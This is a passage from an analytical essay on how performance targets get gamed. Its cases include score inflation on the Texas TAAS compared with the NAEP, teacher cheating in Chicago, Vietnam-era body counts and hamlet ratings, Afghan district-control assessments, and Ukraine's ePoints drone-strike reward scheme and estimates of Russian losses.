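The same pressure led hospitals to treat more patients and to take more patients off the waiting list. Propper and colleagues thought the removals and suspensions either reflected better list management or were too few to affect patients' health overall. Their evidence is weak because the death rates cover only treated patients, so they might leave out anyone wrongly removed from the list. Death rates also miss most of the harm that delay can do. Bevan and Hood cite a hospital that met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

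### Test scores in Texas

Rewards for test scores can also produce both real and apparent improvement. Suppose a mathematics curriculum contains 100 skills, and the state test covers the same 40 every year. Pupils who know half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones score 50 per cent. Their teachers then drill the 40 tested skills until pupils know three-quarters of them. The state score rises by 25 points, but the score on a test that sampled all 100 skills evenly would rise by only 10. Those 10 points reflect real learning, and the other 15 are score inflation.

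A second test can separate real learning from the effects of test preparation if nobody gains by preparing pupils for it. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) applied this check to what admirers called the "Texas miracle". Researchers at the RAND Corporation, including Daniel Koretz, had by then studied high-stakes tests for about a decade. Texas pupils had to pass the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school, and the results also affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state released the questions each year, and the next year's questions were very similar in format and content.

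The comparison test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. Teachers have little reason to prepare a class for it, because each pupil answers only some of the questions and nobody publishes results for individual pupils or schools.

Klein and colleagues expressed the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. For comparison, small classes raised scores by about 0.25 standard deviations in a well-known Tennessee study. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On the NAEP they rose less than half as much, by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Black and Hispanic pupils also gained more than white pupils on the TAAS, which suggested a narrowing gap, but the gap in NAEP reading scores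 barely narrowed.

In fourth-grade mathematics, by contrast, Texas pupils' NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. Their TAAS gains were larger, although they covered slightly different years. Texas pupils had learned considerably more mathematics, but the state test overstated how much.

The gap between the TAAS and NAEP gains is only a rough measure of score inflation. The TAAS followed the Texas curriculum, so some of the extra gain may be real learning that the NAEP did not cover. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but this would distort the trend only if their effort changed from year to year. Conversely, some distortions could affect both tests. If Texas schools held back more weak pupils, average fourth-grade scores could rise on the NAEP as well, because some of the weakest pupils would still be in third grade.

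Another RAND team had reached a more favourable view of Texas shortly before, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes. That team compared states after adjusting for their pupils' backgrounds, and found that Texas scored relatively well on the NAEP. Klein and colleagues asked whether Texas had improved as much as scores on its own test suggested, so the two teams could both be right.

### Cheating in Chicago

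Unlike teaching to the test, cheating can raise scores without any teaching. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had cheated on standardised tests, for example by changing pupils' answers. They had scores from pupils in the third to seventh grades and combined two kinds of evidence about each class.

They first looked for unexpected changes in scores. If a teacher alters the answer sheets, the class's scores jump that year and tend to drop the next, when the pupils sit the test with someone else, whereas gains from real learning should mostly last. They then looked for suspicious patterns in the answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same run of answers for many pupils, or weak pupils might get the hard questions right after missing the easy ones.

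Either sign can have an innocent explanation. An excellent teacher can produce a large gain, and pupils who learned the same method may make the same mistakes. The two together are much harder to explain innocently. If 5 per cent of honest classes look unusual on each measure, and the two measures are unrelated, only 0.25 per cent would look unusual on both. A much higher figure would suggest cheating.

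Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. Fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often it occurred. In a follow-up experiment, the school system retested selected classes under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes their method had flagged, while classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains.

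The estimate does not show who organised the cheating. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a later analysis of cheating scandals, found that large outbreaks tend to arise when school and district leaders push their staff to take part. The estimate also does not mean that most of a city's test gains are false. If cheating raised scores by a full year's worth of marks in 5 per cent of classes, the city's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year.

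### What a second measure can settle

In all these cases, researchers checked whether reported improvement was real by using a measure with no reward attached: patients' own accounts, discharge records, the NAEP or a supervised retest. The organisation being judged can produce such a measure itself. English hospitals compiled the discharge records, but gained nothing under the targets by falsifying them.

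An unrewarded measure can show that an improvement is real, but showing that the target caused it also requires a comparison with somewhere that had no such target. Both checks shrink the reading gain reported for white fourth-graders in Texas. Their scores rose by about 0.31 on the TAAS but by only 0.13 on the unrewarded NAEP. White pupils elsewhere in the country were improving too, and the Texas gain exceeded the national one by only 0.08. About a quarter of the reported gain could therefore be an effect of the Texas system. Even that comparison is imperfect, because several other states were also starting to reward test scores.

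The emergency department surveys pass only the first of these checks. Patients reported shorter stays, but without similar surveys from Scotland or Wales, it is unclear how much the four-hour target contributed.

The second measure also has to cover whatever people might neglect to meet the target. Texas schools that spent more time preparing for the TAAS often had less time for other subjects. If they cut science lessons to practise reading, evaluators could use NAEP reading scores to confirm that pupils read better, but those scores would not measure what pupils had missed in science.

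## Body counts and attrition from Verdun to Vietnam

Armies have judged whole campaigns by enemy losses, usually when captured ground was no longer a useful guide to who was winning. But the enemy keeps the records that would confirm a count of its dead, so a general who doubts his army's count cannot check it the way an evaluator can check a school's test scores by giving its pupils another test.

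### Attrition as a theory of victory

Attrition is a strategy of winning by destroying enemy people and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. The arithmetic is simple:

enemy strength next month = strength this month + replacements − losses

Losses include prisoners, deserters and the badly wounded as well as the dead. An army of 200,000 that loses 8,000 men a month and receives 10,000 is growing, even if its opponent reports a high body count. If its losses rise to 12,000, it shrinks by 2,000 a month, and at that rate it would take more than eight years to disappear. Attrition wins sooner only if the losses leave the enemy too weak to hold its positions or if they persuade its leaders to give up. A count of the dead doesn't measure how many replacements the enemy can find or how many losses it will tolerate. A commander who relies on attrition needs to know both, for his own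 side as well as the enemy's.

In February 1916 the German army attacked the French fortress city of Verdun. The German commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, later wrote that he had expected France to bleed to death defending a place it could not give up. The main evidence that he planned this beforehand is a memorandum printed in his memoirs, and some historians think he composed it afterwards to explain a failed offensive. Falkenhayn believed that the exchange favoured Germany, with the French losing five men for every two Germans. The usual modern estimates are about 377,000 French casualties and 337,000 German, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1. That ratio was unfavourable to Germany because France and its allies had more men to draw on.

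That July the British commander, Douglas Haig, attacked on the Somme alongside the French. After a month he told London that the Germans had used up 30 divisions and would struggle to find men in another six weeks. Germany did run short of soldiers, as Haig predicted, but not until 1918, and its army fought on for more than two years after his report. British and French casualties on the Somme came to roughly 620,000. Estimates of German casualties range from about 430,000 to well over 600,000, so historians still disagree about which side lost more.

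### The crossover point

American ground troops entered the war in South Vietnam in 1965. They fought North Vietnamese army regulars and the Viet Cong, southern communist insurgents who had large units of their own and a political organisation in the villages. There was no front line, and troops often left the ground they had fought over. In *No Sure Victory*, a history of how the US Army measured progress in the war, Daddis (2009) describes commanders looking for a measure to replace territory.

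General William Westmoreland led the American headquarters, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV). He compared South Vietnam to a house. Guerrillas and political agents were termites eating at the foundations, while the large enemy units were "bully boys" waiting outside with crowbars. American troops would keep the large units away so that the South Vietnamese could deal with the guerrillas and agents. Killing enemy soldiers was supposed to weaken the large units, which would make the villages safer and so allow the government to win the villagers' support.

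In February 1966, at a conference in Honolulu, Westmoreland's civilian superiors gave him goals for the year. He was to increase the share of the population living in secure areas by 10 per cent, open more roads and railways, and bring another 235,000 people into pacified (government-controlled) areas. By the end of the year, he was also to be destroying enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Officials called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point". Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, later explained that the army counted bodies to determine how close it was to that point.

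The crossover point is hard to locate even with good data, because it depends on the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If the enemy receives 10,000 replacements a month and the army estimates enemy losses at 11,000, a 20 per cent error either way would put true losses between roughly 9,000 and 13,000, so the enemy force could be growing or shrinking. In practice, MACV was also unsure of the number of replacements and the enemy's starting strength. Its staff argued over whether part-time guerrillas, local militias and political workers belonged in the total, and a CIA analyst later accused MACV of deliberately understating enemy strength to make attrition appear to be working.

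MACV's own estimate of enemy strength in South Vietnam rose from 230,000 in January 1966 to 282,000 in August. If both figures were right, the enemy had more than replaced its losses in those months. A press report a year later gave a figure of 297,000. Some of the apparent growth may reflect better intelligence, but neither of the later figures suggests that the enemy was running out of soldiers.

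### How a unit produced a count

After a fight, soldiers searched the ground and reported the bodies they found. MACV's 1966 rules defined a confirmed kill as a body that someone had counted. To be included, the dead had to be males of fighting age or other people known to have carried arms. Units were not supposed to report probable kills, and observers in aircraft were supposed to apply the same standard as soldiers on the ground.

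These rules would have inflated the count even if every soldier had followed them honestly. A dead 25-year-old farmer counted under them even if he was unarmed, because only women, children and old men had to have carried arms. MACV nevertheless treated the total as the number of enemy soldiers killed.

Units counted more loosely than the rules required. Soldiers rarely marked the bodies, so a second patrol could count them again. Artillery and napalm often left nothing to count, and some units accepted a canteen as evidence of a dead soldier. One cavalry commander recalled that when headquarters asked for casualties his men couldn't count, he guessed. As estimates passed up the chain of command, they became indistinguishable from counts. When a siege of an American camp near Pleiku ended in 1965, MACV's chief of staff wanted a figure for a briefing, but the defenders had not yet gone outside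 to look. The camp's commander eventually reported 40 enemy casualties, but by then officials in Saigon had announced five times as many.

Studies disagree about how far these errors distorted the total. Analysts in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office estimated that enemy deaths were 29 per cent below MACV's count for 1966 and 34 per cent below it for 1967. They could not tell how much of the difference came from double-counting, false reports or civilian deaths. Other studies concluded that the counts were, if anything, too low. Askonas (2017) argues in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that MACV's total was probably within 15 or 20 per cent of the truth, based on what historians now know of North Vietnamese losses. He adds that bombing and artillery accounted for the largest share of the count, and that officers assessed those deaths more cautiously than infantry patrols did. His argument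 is hard to reconcile with the accounts of dismembered bodies and canteens.

A total can also be nearly right because its errors cancel. Civilians whom soldiers counted as Viet Cong could offset enemy soldiers who died of their wounds where no American saw them. Such a total might give a rough estimate of enemy losses across the country, but it would not help a general decide whether a particular battalion was killing soldiers or villagers.

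### Promotion and conduct

Officers usually commanded a unit in the field for only six to twelve months, which was long enough for almost any commander to seek out combat but too short for all but a few to win over a district. One general staff officer told army historians that superiors judged commanders by how many enemy they killed and how many operations they launched. In October 1966 McNamara visited a division and complained that its body count was lower than another's. The Systems Analysis office pointed out that nobody was penalized for claiming too many enemy dead, whereas a low claim led to questions about why so many Americans had died for so little.

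The 25th Infantry Division turned the incentive into a contest among its platoons, called "Best of the Pack":

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each "possible body count" | +10 |
| Each captured weapon of the kind that needs a crew | +100 |
| Each captured tactical radio | +200 |
| Each American killed | −500 |

The contest had some protection against false claims, because a captured radio is much harder to invent than a body. But a platoon that lost a man could recover the lost points by reporting 50 possible bodies, and the contest awarded no points for keeping a road open or a village quiet.

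The body count affected officers even when nobody pressed them about it. Colonel Donald Siebert, who commanded a brigade in the 9th Infantry Division, recalled that his superior did not put undue emphasis on body counts. Still, when his brigade reported few kills, he began to wonder whether his tactics were too cautious or his intelligence poor. He reviewed his operations and concluded that his battalions were protecting the area and the enemy was avoiding them, which meant that a low count was consistent with success.

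Counting the dead also encouraged the use of heavy weapons, which killed more people at less risk to American troops. In Operation Masher, in early 1966, the army counted 1,342 enemy dead and destroyed 15 hamlets. The overall commander said he had no troops to spare for pacifying the area afterwards, and the Viet Cong returned when the Americans left. As in the multitask model, the reward drew effort towards the measured task and away from pacification. Shelling hamlets also set pacification back by making their people harder to win over.

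### Operation Speedy Express

Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division's campaign in the Mekong Delta, began in December 1968 under Major General Julian Ewell, an enthusiast for the body count. When it ended in May 1969, the division had reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 prisoners but had captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 deaths it reported.

The ratio of bodies to weapons is a useful check because a unit cannot hand in a rifle it doesn't have. Some gap is normal because survivors carry off the weapons of the dead, helicopter crews cannot land to collect them, and not every guerrilla had one. When the South Vietnamese army invaded Laos in 1971, MACV reported about 14,000 enemy dead and 6,600 weapons captured or destroyed, or roughly one weapon for every two bodies. The comparison is imperfect because the troops in Laos were well-armed regulars and the weapons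 figure includes ones that were destroyed. Even so, the gap in the delta is wide enough to suggest that many of the people Ewell's division killed there were unarmed. In 1972 the journalist Kevin Buckley reported in *Newsweek* that one American official estimated that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians.

Pacification officials were furious because they thought the operation had undone years of work. General Creighton Abrams, who had replaced Westmoreland in 1968, nevertheless promoted Ewell and gave him a larger command. According to one of his biographers, Abrams believed the war should be measured by the security of the population, not the body count. But his officers could see that the body count had helped Ewell.

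### An enemy that could choose its losses

Even an accurate count would have misled Westmoreland about where the war was heading, because the enemy largely controlled its own losses. One army report found that enemy forces had started 88 per cent of the fighting, nearly half of it by ambush. By 1967 more than 96 per cent of engagements involved units of company size or smaller. When losses rose too high, the enemy stopped fighting and waited.

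In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, the Americans fought the Viet Cong's 9th Division near the Cambodian border and reported 1,016 enemy casualties. Major General William DePuy, who directed much of the fighting, thought his troops had crippled the division, but it had withdrawn towards its Cambodian bases and came back after the Americans left. In February 1967 Westmoreland sent 30,000 troops into the same region to destroy it in Operation Junction City. They reported another 2,728 casualties, but the Viet Cong withdrew and returned again.

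The Systems Analysis office found at the time that enemy losses depended much more on whether the enemy chose to stand and fight than on how active American forces were, and that the enemy was keeping its losses at a level it could sustain. More American troops or patrols would not necessarily bring closer the crossover point, at which enemy losses would exceed replacements. North Vietnam could also increase replacements by sending more men south, and the destruction of the countryside helped the Viet Cong to recruit.

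Askonas thinks that MACV's estimate of enemy dead was good enough, and that the attrition calculation failed because American leaders greatly underestimated the losses North Vietnam would accept and its ability to control them. The enemy's tolerance for losses was the most important quantity in the theory, and MACV had no measure of it. In March 1967 Westmoreland warned President Johnson that the war could go on indefinitely unless the Viet Cong's organisation fell apart or the Americans stopped the flow of men from the north. Four months later he assured McNamara that "we are winning slowly but steadily".

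### The Hamlet Evaluation System

MACV also tried to measure who controlled the countryside, but its early reports were so rough that villages changed category because of "administrative reevaluations" rather than events on the ground. In late 1966 McNamara asked the CIA to design a better system, and MACV began using the resulting Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967.

Each month more than 250 American district advisers graded the hamlets in their areas from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators. These covered security, such as Viet Cong military and political activity, and development, such as local government, health, schools and the economy. A computer combined the grades into an overall rating for each hamlet. The Viet Cong had left A hamlets and government officials lived there among the people, while the officials for E hamlets slept elsewhere for safety.

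The system covered much more of what the war was about than a body count did. It applied the same questions to hamlets across a varied country every month, so officials could look for places where conditions were getting worse. Robert Komer, who ran the American side of the pacification program, said he wanted it for managing the program as well as reporting progress.

The Hamlet Evaluation System's grades were only as accurate as the advisers' knowledge. The average adviser was responsible for 37 hamlets and had to give 666 separate grades a month. Most advisers did not speak Vietnamese and relied on interpreters and local officials. A hamlet chief who expected the Viet Cong to outlast the Americans had good reason to be careful about what he told an adviser.

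Advisers also learned that low ratings got them into trouble. One lieutenant lowered the security ratings of his hamlets after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby. Several colonels summoned him to explain, and he understood that his report was not what they wanted. Another officer who had reported a decline said it might be "a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet". After a briefing in May 1967, Westmoreland wrote in his journal that optimism had again distorted the reports. MACV was already giving the ratings to the press as evidence of progress, although its staff had cautioned that they might not be reliable until the summer.

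Robert Thompson, a British expert on insurgency, pointed out a deeper problem with counting attacks, which may stop either because the government is in control or because the insurgents are so well established that they no longer need to fight. He preferred to look at how much information villagers volunteered. Major Robert Osborn, who had served in a northern province, suggested a simple version of this test, which was whether villagers warned soldiers about mines on the road. Such a warning can get a villager killed, so it is better evidence of his loyalties than anything he tells an official. But warnings are difficult to record systematically, and if the army had rewarded units for the number they received, units would soon have inflated their counts.

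### What the generals thought

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam. Of those who replied, 55 per cent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American killed, a "misleading device to estimate progress". A majority thought that units had inflated their body counts, and one general wrote that the counts were "often blatant lies". However, three-quarters said the Hamlet Evaluation System was about as good as anyone could devise, despite its weaknesses.

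The generals answered after American troops had left Vietnam, when it was easier to criticise the numbers than it would have been in 1967. Their criticism is still credible, because many of them had commanded the units that produced the counts and had an interest in defending them. Their approval of the hamlet ratings is weaker evidence, because it shows only that they could think of nothing better, and the ratings could still have been poor.

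### Was the body count the measure of the war?

Most histories of the Vietnam War treat the body count as the U.S. Army's main or only measure of success. In this account, commanders who understood only conventional war could not measure progress by towns captured, so they counted the dead instead, and this led them to fight the wrong kind of war.

Daddis calls this an "inaccurate simplification" and argues that MACV "went about measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing". MACV's monthly reports covered enemy attacks, air strikes, lost weapons, roads, base areas, hamlet defences and control of the population, and Askonas puts the number of metrics at more than 180. By late 1967 the progress briefing at Westmoreland's conferences had 65 charts, and the officer who gave it said that no senior general showed more interest in one indicator than in another. At a conference in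 November 1966 the staff reported that the Americans had fired 40,660 rounds of naval gunfire and dropped 167 million leaflets, without asking what either had achieved. The army in Vietnam eventually produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

He gives two reasons: few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency, and MACV never settled on a strategy that would have told them which measures mattered. A body count made sense for a battle against North Vietnamese regiments in the highlands, but was of little use for judging whether the Viet Cong were losing control of a village in the Mekong Delta. Crane (2012), in *No Sure Victory*, a review of the book that grew out of this research, agrees that the army "mistook effort for progress". The staff reported increases in shells fired and missions flown, which are inputs and activities, as though they were results.

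The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because the familiar one describes what officers were rewarded for and Daddis's describes what headquarters collected. Daddis himself describes body counts becoming what the political scientist Scott Gartner calls a "dominant indicator" for many units from late 1965. That November the 1st Cavalry Division fought North Vietnamese regulars in the Ia Drang valley, and Westmoreland called the result an "unprecedented victory" because his troops had killed and captured more of the enemy than in any earlier battle. The division received a presidential citation, and other commanders concluded that high body counts would be rewarded. MACV could collect dozens of statistics in Saigon while a battalion commander in the field worried mainly about the body count.

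Daddis's diagnosis is less convincing where it implies that better analysis would have rescued MACV, because good analysis already existed. The Systems Analysis office had explained why attrition was failing, and a study for the army's chief of staff argued in March 1966 that the war would be won or lost in the villages. MACV recommended reducing that study to a "conceptual document", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for restrictions on its circulation. Officers committed to a strategy were reluctant to accept evidence against it, and they might have resisted another well-designed indicator too.

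Askonas is more pessimistic, concluding from Goodhart's law that no choice of metrics would have solved the problem. The hamlet ratings partly support him, since advisers came under pressure to inflate a measure much closer to the war's purpose than a body count. But inflation is a separate problem from a mistaken theory. Hiding the count from MACV's field commanders would have removed most of the reason to inflate it, though Westmoreland still would not have known how many deaths North Vietnam was prepared to accept.

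### Why the count worked better in Korea

In a 1995 comparison of the Korean and Vietnam wars, Gartner and Marissa Edson Myers traced the US Army's body count back to Korea. In the first year of the Korean War, the armies moved up and down the peninsula, so anyone could follow progress on a map. By the middle of 1951, the front had settled, negotiations had begun, and the American aim had changed from winning territory to inflicting more losses than China and North Korea would bear. The army then began measuring success by enemy casualties.

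The count suited that war better. Most of the enemy's soldiers wore uniforms and fought from fixed positions, so the army was much less likely to mistake civilians for combatants. The front also provided an independent check. If the army had badly overstated the enemy's losses, it would eventually have noticed that the enemy could still attack, and any lost ground would have shown on the map. In Vietnam an enemy unit could withdraw across a border to recover, as the 9th Division did, and the Americans would learn only when it returned that they had overestimated their success.

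Deaths in Korea were also more directly connected to the result the Americans wanted. They needed the communist governments to accept an armistice along the existing front line, and the armistice could work without South Korea's government winning over villagers behind that line. Even so, the fighting continued for two years after talks began, and Stalin's death in March 1953 probably helped to end it. The body count was a reasonable measure of the pressure on China and North Korea, but the Americans could not have used it to predict when those governments would give in.

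## Measuring war since Vietnam: Afghanistan and Ukraine

After Vietnam, American commanders avoided judging a war by its enemy dead, at least in public. "We don't do body counts," General Tommy Franks said in 2002, while running the American campaign in Afghanistan. For part of 2018, however, the American headquarters in Kabul again announced how many Taliban fighters its forces had killed. Commanders had no obvious replacement for body counts, because the Afghan war, like the one in Vietnam, had no front line.

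### District control in Afghanistan

The NATO mission in Afghanistan tried to measure who controlled the country by putting each of 407 districts into one of five categories, from government control to insurgent control. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American government watchdog, published the totals in its quarterly reports. The Afghan government controlled or influenced 72 per cent of districts in November 2015 but only 54 per cent in October 2018.

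In April 2019 SIGAR reported that the mission had stopped making these assessments. The mission considered them partly subjective and of little use for its commander's decisions. SIGAR objected that they were the only unclassified measure from the mission that consistently tracked security across the country.

The mission's criticism was fair, since a remote district counted as much as a crowded one and the grades depended on judgement. But a rough measure can show a trend, and this one had moved against the government for three years. It gave little warning of how the war would end, because a map of who held each district could not measure how many Afghan soldiers would go on fighting without American support. In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, the Taliban captured Kabul and almost every provincial capital within two weeks, many of them with little resistance.

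Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine intelligence officer, had argued in *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) that centralised metrics work poorly in counterinsurgency. Headquarters chooses the indicators, units everywhere report on them, and staff add up the results. The totals leave out the local knowledge needed to interpret each number. For example, a rise in attacks may mean that insurgents are getting stronger, or that troops have entered an area the insurgents used to hold unopposed. Connable proposed that each level of command, starting with the battalion, write its own account using whatever data mattered locally, and that headquarters keep those accounts attached to its summary.

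This would have helped a general interpret a number, but it would not have removed the pressure to be optimistic. The American advisers who graded Vietnamese hamlets knew their districts and still learned not to report declines. Written accounts are also harder to compare than grades.

### Ukraine's casualty goals

Ukraine has adopted the kind of centralised count that Connable distrusted. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its new defence minister, set a goal of killing 50,000 Russian soldiers a month, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Strategic goal is to eliminate 50,000 Russian soldiers per month* (2026). He said Ukrainian forces had killed 35,000 in December and verified every death on video. The Public's *Losses in the war against Ukraine may exceed 500,000 dead* describes the same 35,000 as killed or seriously wounded. The difference matters because some of the wounded return to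 the front.

The goal exceeded Russia's recruitment, which Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, puts at 30,000 to 35,000 soldiers a month. If Russia lost 50,000 a month, President Vladimir Putin would have to order another unpopular mobilisation, negotiate, or accept a shrinking army. Fedorov's plan also called for killing 200 Russians for each square kilometre they seized, as Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin report in RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026).

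### How ePoints works

Ukraine also rewarded units for the strikes it counted, through a scheme called ePoints. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that units film their strikes and upload the videos. Analysts in Kyiv verify each hit, decide which unit made it and whether it destroyed the target or only damaged it, and award points. Units can spend the points on Brave1 Market, a government website with more than 1,600 products, including drones and ground robots. The Ministry of Defence pays the manufacturers.

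A destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as much as killing him, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. Officials change the values as the fighting changes. They raised the value of killing a soldier from 2 points to 6 when Russia began to attack with small groups on foot or on motorbikes. By August 2026 it was 12, according to *Ukraine uses business principles to maximize Russia’s casualties and economic costs* (Ma, 2026).

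Soldiers told the BBC that the scheme replaced the drones they used up and encouraged exhausted troops. The government also gained a detailed record of the fighting because, according to Fedorov, 90 to 95 per cent of fighting units took part. President of Ukraine (2026) reports nearly 820,000 recorded drone strikes in 2025.

The video requirement prevents some of the counting errors made in Vietnam. A commander cannot turn a guess into a confirmed kill, and analysts can notice when two units submit video of the same body. But the camera may not show whether a wounded man later dies, and it misses many people killed out of sight by artillery or mines. The count can therefore be too high or too low even if nobody cheats.

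A soldier named Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim one another's hits, and that some deliberately attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. A second strike can be worthwhile because the Russians might repair the vehicle, but the points give a crew a reason to strike again even when the drone would be more useful elsewhere.

In dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a large Ukrainian military charity, asks why Ukraine was still losing towns if its drone units had become so efficient. Nobody earned points for holding Pokrovsk, a city in the Donetsk region, or for stopping the Russians from going around it. Drone units also earned nothing for other work that kept the front line stable. He thought the points table had begun to determine priorities in place of the commander.

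Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this. Ukraine can add tasks to its reward scheme, and it has extended the scheme to ground robots. Holding a town is harder to reward because it depends on many units over several months, and no single video proves which units were responsible.

### The price of a square kilometre

Fedorov's second goal compares losses with territory. Outsiders can check territory more easily than losses, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, publishes daily maps of the front. ISW found that Russian forces seized or consolidated 196.51 square kilometres in November 2026, but made a net gain of only 19.89 after subtracting the ground they lost. Obozrevatel's *У листопаді армія Путіна зазнала рекордних втрат* (2026) reported a claim by Ukraine's General Staff that 68,104 Russians were killed or seriously wounded that month,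 the highest monthly figure of the war.

In October, by contrast, Russia had lost ground overall. ISW's own account, Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), gives 139.85 square kilometres seized and 167.14 lost, and quotes a General Staff claim of 54,400 killed or seriously wounded. Dividing the claimed losses by these areas gives very different results:

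| Month and measure of Russian gains | Area (sq km) | Claimed losses per sq km |
|---|---|---|
| November, including ground infiltrated but not controlled | 232.25 | 293 |
| November, gross | 196.51 | 347 |
| November, net | 19.89 | 3,424 |
| October, gross | 139.85 | 389 |
| October, net | −27.29 | no meaningful value |

October's net figures would give about −1,993 losses per square kilometre. Russia took heavy losses and ended the month with less land, so there was no net gain to divide the losses by. The ratio also becomes unstable as the net gain approaches zero. If ISW's net figure for November were wrong by up to 10 square kilometres, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2,300 to 6,900.

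Errors of that size are plausible, because mapmakers disagree by much more. *Ukraine war latest* (Goyette, 2025) reports that the Ukrainian project DeepState counted Russian gains of about 505 square kilometres for November 2025. HotNews.ro's *Rusia a ocupat luna trecută cea mai mare suprafață din Ucraina* gives a figure of 701 for the same month, which the news agency AFP calculated from ISW's data. The gap is about ten times Russia's net gain in November 2026.

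The gross ratio is steadier, but it depends on which ground and which losses are counted. About 36 per cent of the ground in November's gross figure was in places that Russian troops had already infiltrated, and excluding that ground raises the ratio from 347 to about 540. The ratio also cannot be compared directly with Fedorov's goal of 200 deaths per square kilometre, because the General Staff counts the seriously wounded as well as the dead. If 62 per cent of the losses were deaths, a share that President Volodymyr Zelensky gave in March, there were about 215 deaths per square kilometre in November and Ukraine met the goal. If only half were deaths, the figure was 173, which is below the goal.

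Area is also a crude measure of military value. In November Russia concentrated its attacks near the town of Dobropillia to try to cut the road to the city of Kramatorsk. It took some ground but did not reach the road. A square kilometre containing that road would count the same as one of empty fields. The national total also hides local differences, as Connable would have expected. Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* reports Russian advances of nearly 60 square kilometres in the Kharkiv region and 80 around Donetsk, and losses of about 40 around Dnipro and 60 around Sumy.

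### Losses against recruitment

As with the crossover point in Vietnam, Russia's army shrinks only if its losses exceed its replacements, which include recruits and wounded men who return to the front. In July 2026 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated Russian casualties at 30,000 to 34,000 a month and recruitment at about 27,000, as The Debrief reported. As recently as February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had judged that Russia could still cover its losses of men and equipment. By November ISW thought recruitment was below losses, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces cede more ground than they take for second straight month* (2026) describes a declining flow of contract recruits.

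The size of the shortfall depends on how many of the wounded return to fight. With October's 54,400 losses and an assumed 32,000 recruits, Russia's army shrank by about 22,000 if none of the wounded returned. If 62 per cent of the losses were deaths and all the wounded eventually returned, the army permanently lost about 33,700 men and hardly shrank. If all of November's wounded also returned, that month's losses would have removed about 10,000 men from the army. Many of the seriously wounded will never fight again, so the actual shortfall is somewhere between these extremes. Meduza's *Russia’s military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) warns that Russia's practice of sending wounded men back to the front obscures the true toll. A man wounded twice can also be counted twice in a casualty total.

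Recruitment can change too. Russia could order a new mobilisation, which Putin has avoided since late 2022, and the shortfall might disappear for a time. The political damage from that order would be part of what Ukraine hoped to achieve, but comparing losses with recruits does not measure it.

### Claimed losses, estimated deaths and confirmed deaths

Reports often use "casualties" and "deaths" interchangeably, but the main figures for Russia differ by more than a factor of five because they count different things.

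| What the figure covers | Russian total | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| Killed and wounded, claimed by Ukraine | 1,639,641 | late November 2026 |
| Killed, wounded and missing, estimated by CSIS | 1.4 million | mid-2026 |
| Deaths, estimated by Mediazona and Meduza | 700,000–720,000 | end of September 2026 |
| Deaths already registered | 490,000 | end of September 2026 |
| Deaths confirmed individually | 285,881 | early November 2026 |

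Mediazona and Meduza are independent Russian news organisations. Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service compile the list of individual deaths from social media posts, photographs of graves and official sources, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026). The list gives a minimum count because many deaths leave no public trace.

The higher estimates rely on records that hackers took from Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency, in November 2026. According to UNN's *Russia's losses in the war may have reached 720,000* (2026), the 490,000 registered deaths include 425,000 recorded as combat deaths. Another 45,000 were missing men whom courts had declared dead. The journalists identified the remaining 20,000 from indirect evidence, such as shrapnel wounds.

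The journalists used a method from insurance mathematics to estimate the deaths that officials had not yet registered. Suppose officials usually register half of all deaths within six months. If they have registered 10,000 deaths from a month that ended six months ago, the real number for that month is probably about 20,000. The correction is largest for recent months, so almost all the uncertainty falls in the last year, according to Fakti.bg's *New Estimate Reveals Scale of Russian Losses* (2026). The estimate would also be wrong if registration delays had changed since the period used to calculate them.

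The journalists believe the leaked data are genuine because they match inheritance records, court rulings and Mediazona's own list. Rosstat denies that anyone succeeded in stealing the data, and the *New York Times* verified neither the data nor the method, according to Fakti.bg's *NYT* (2026).

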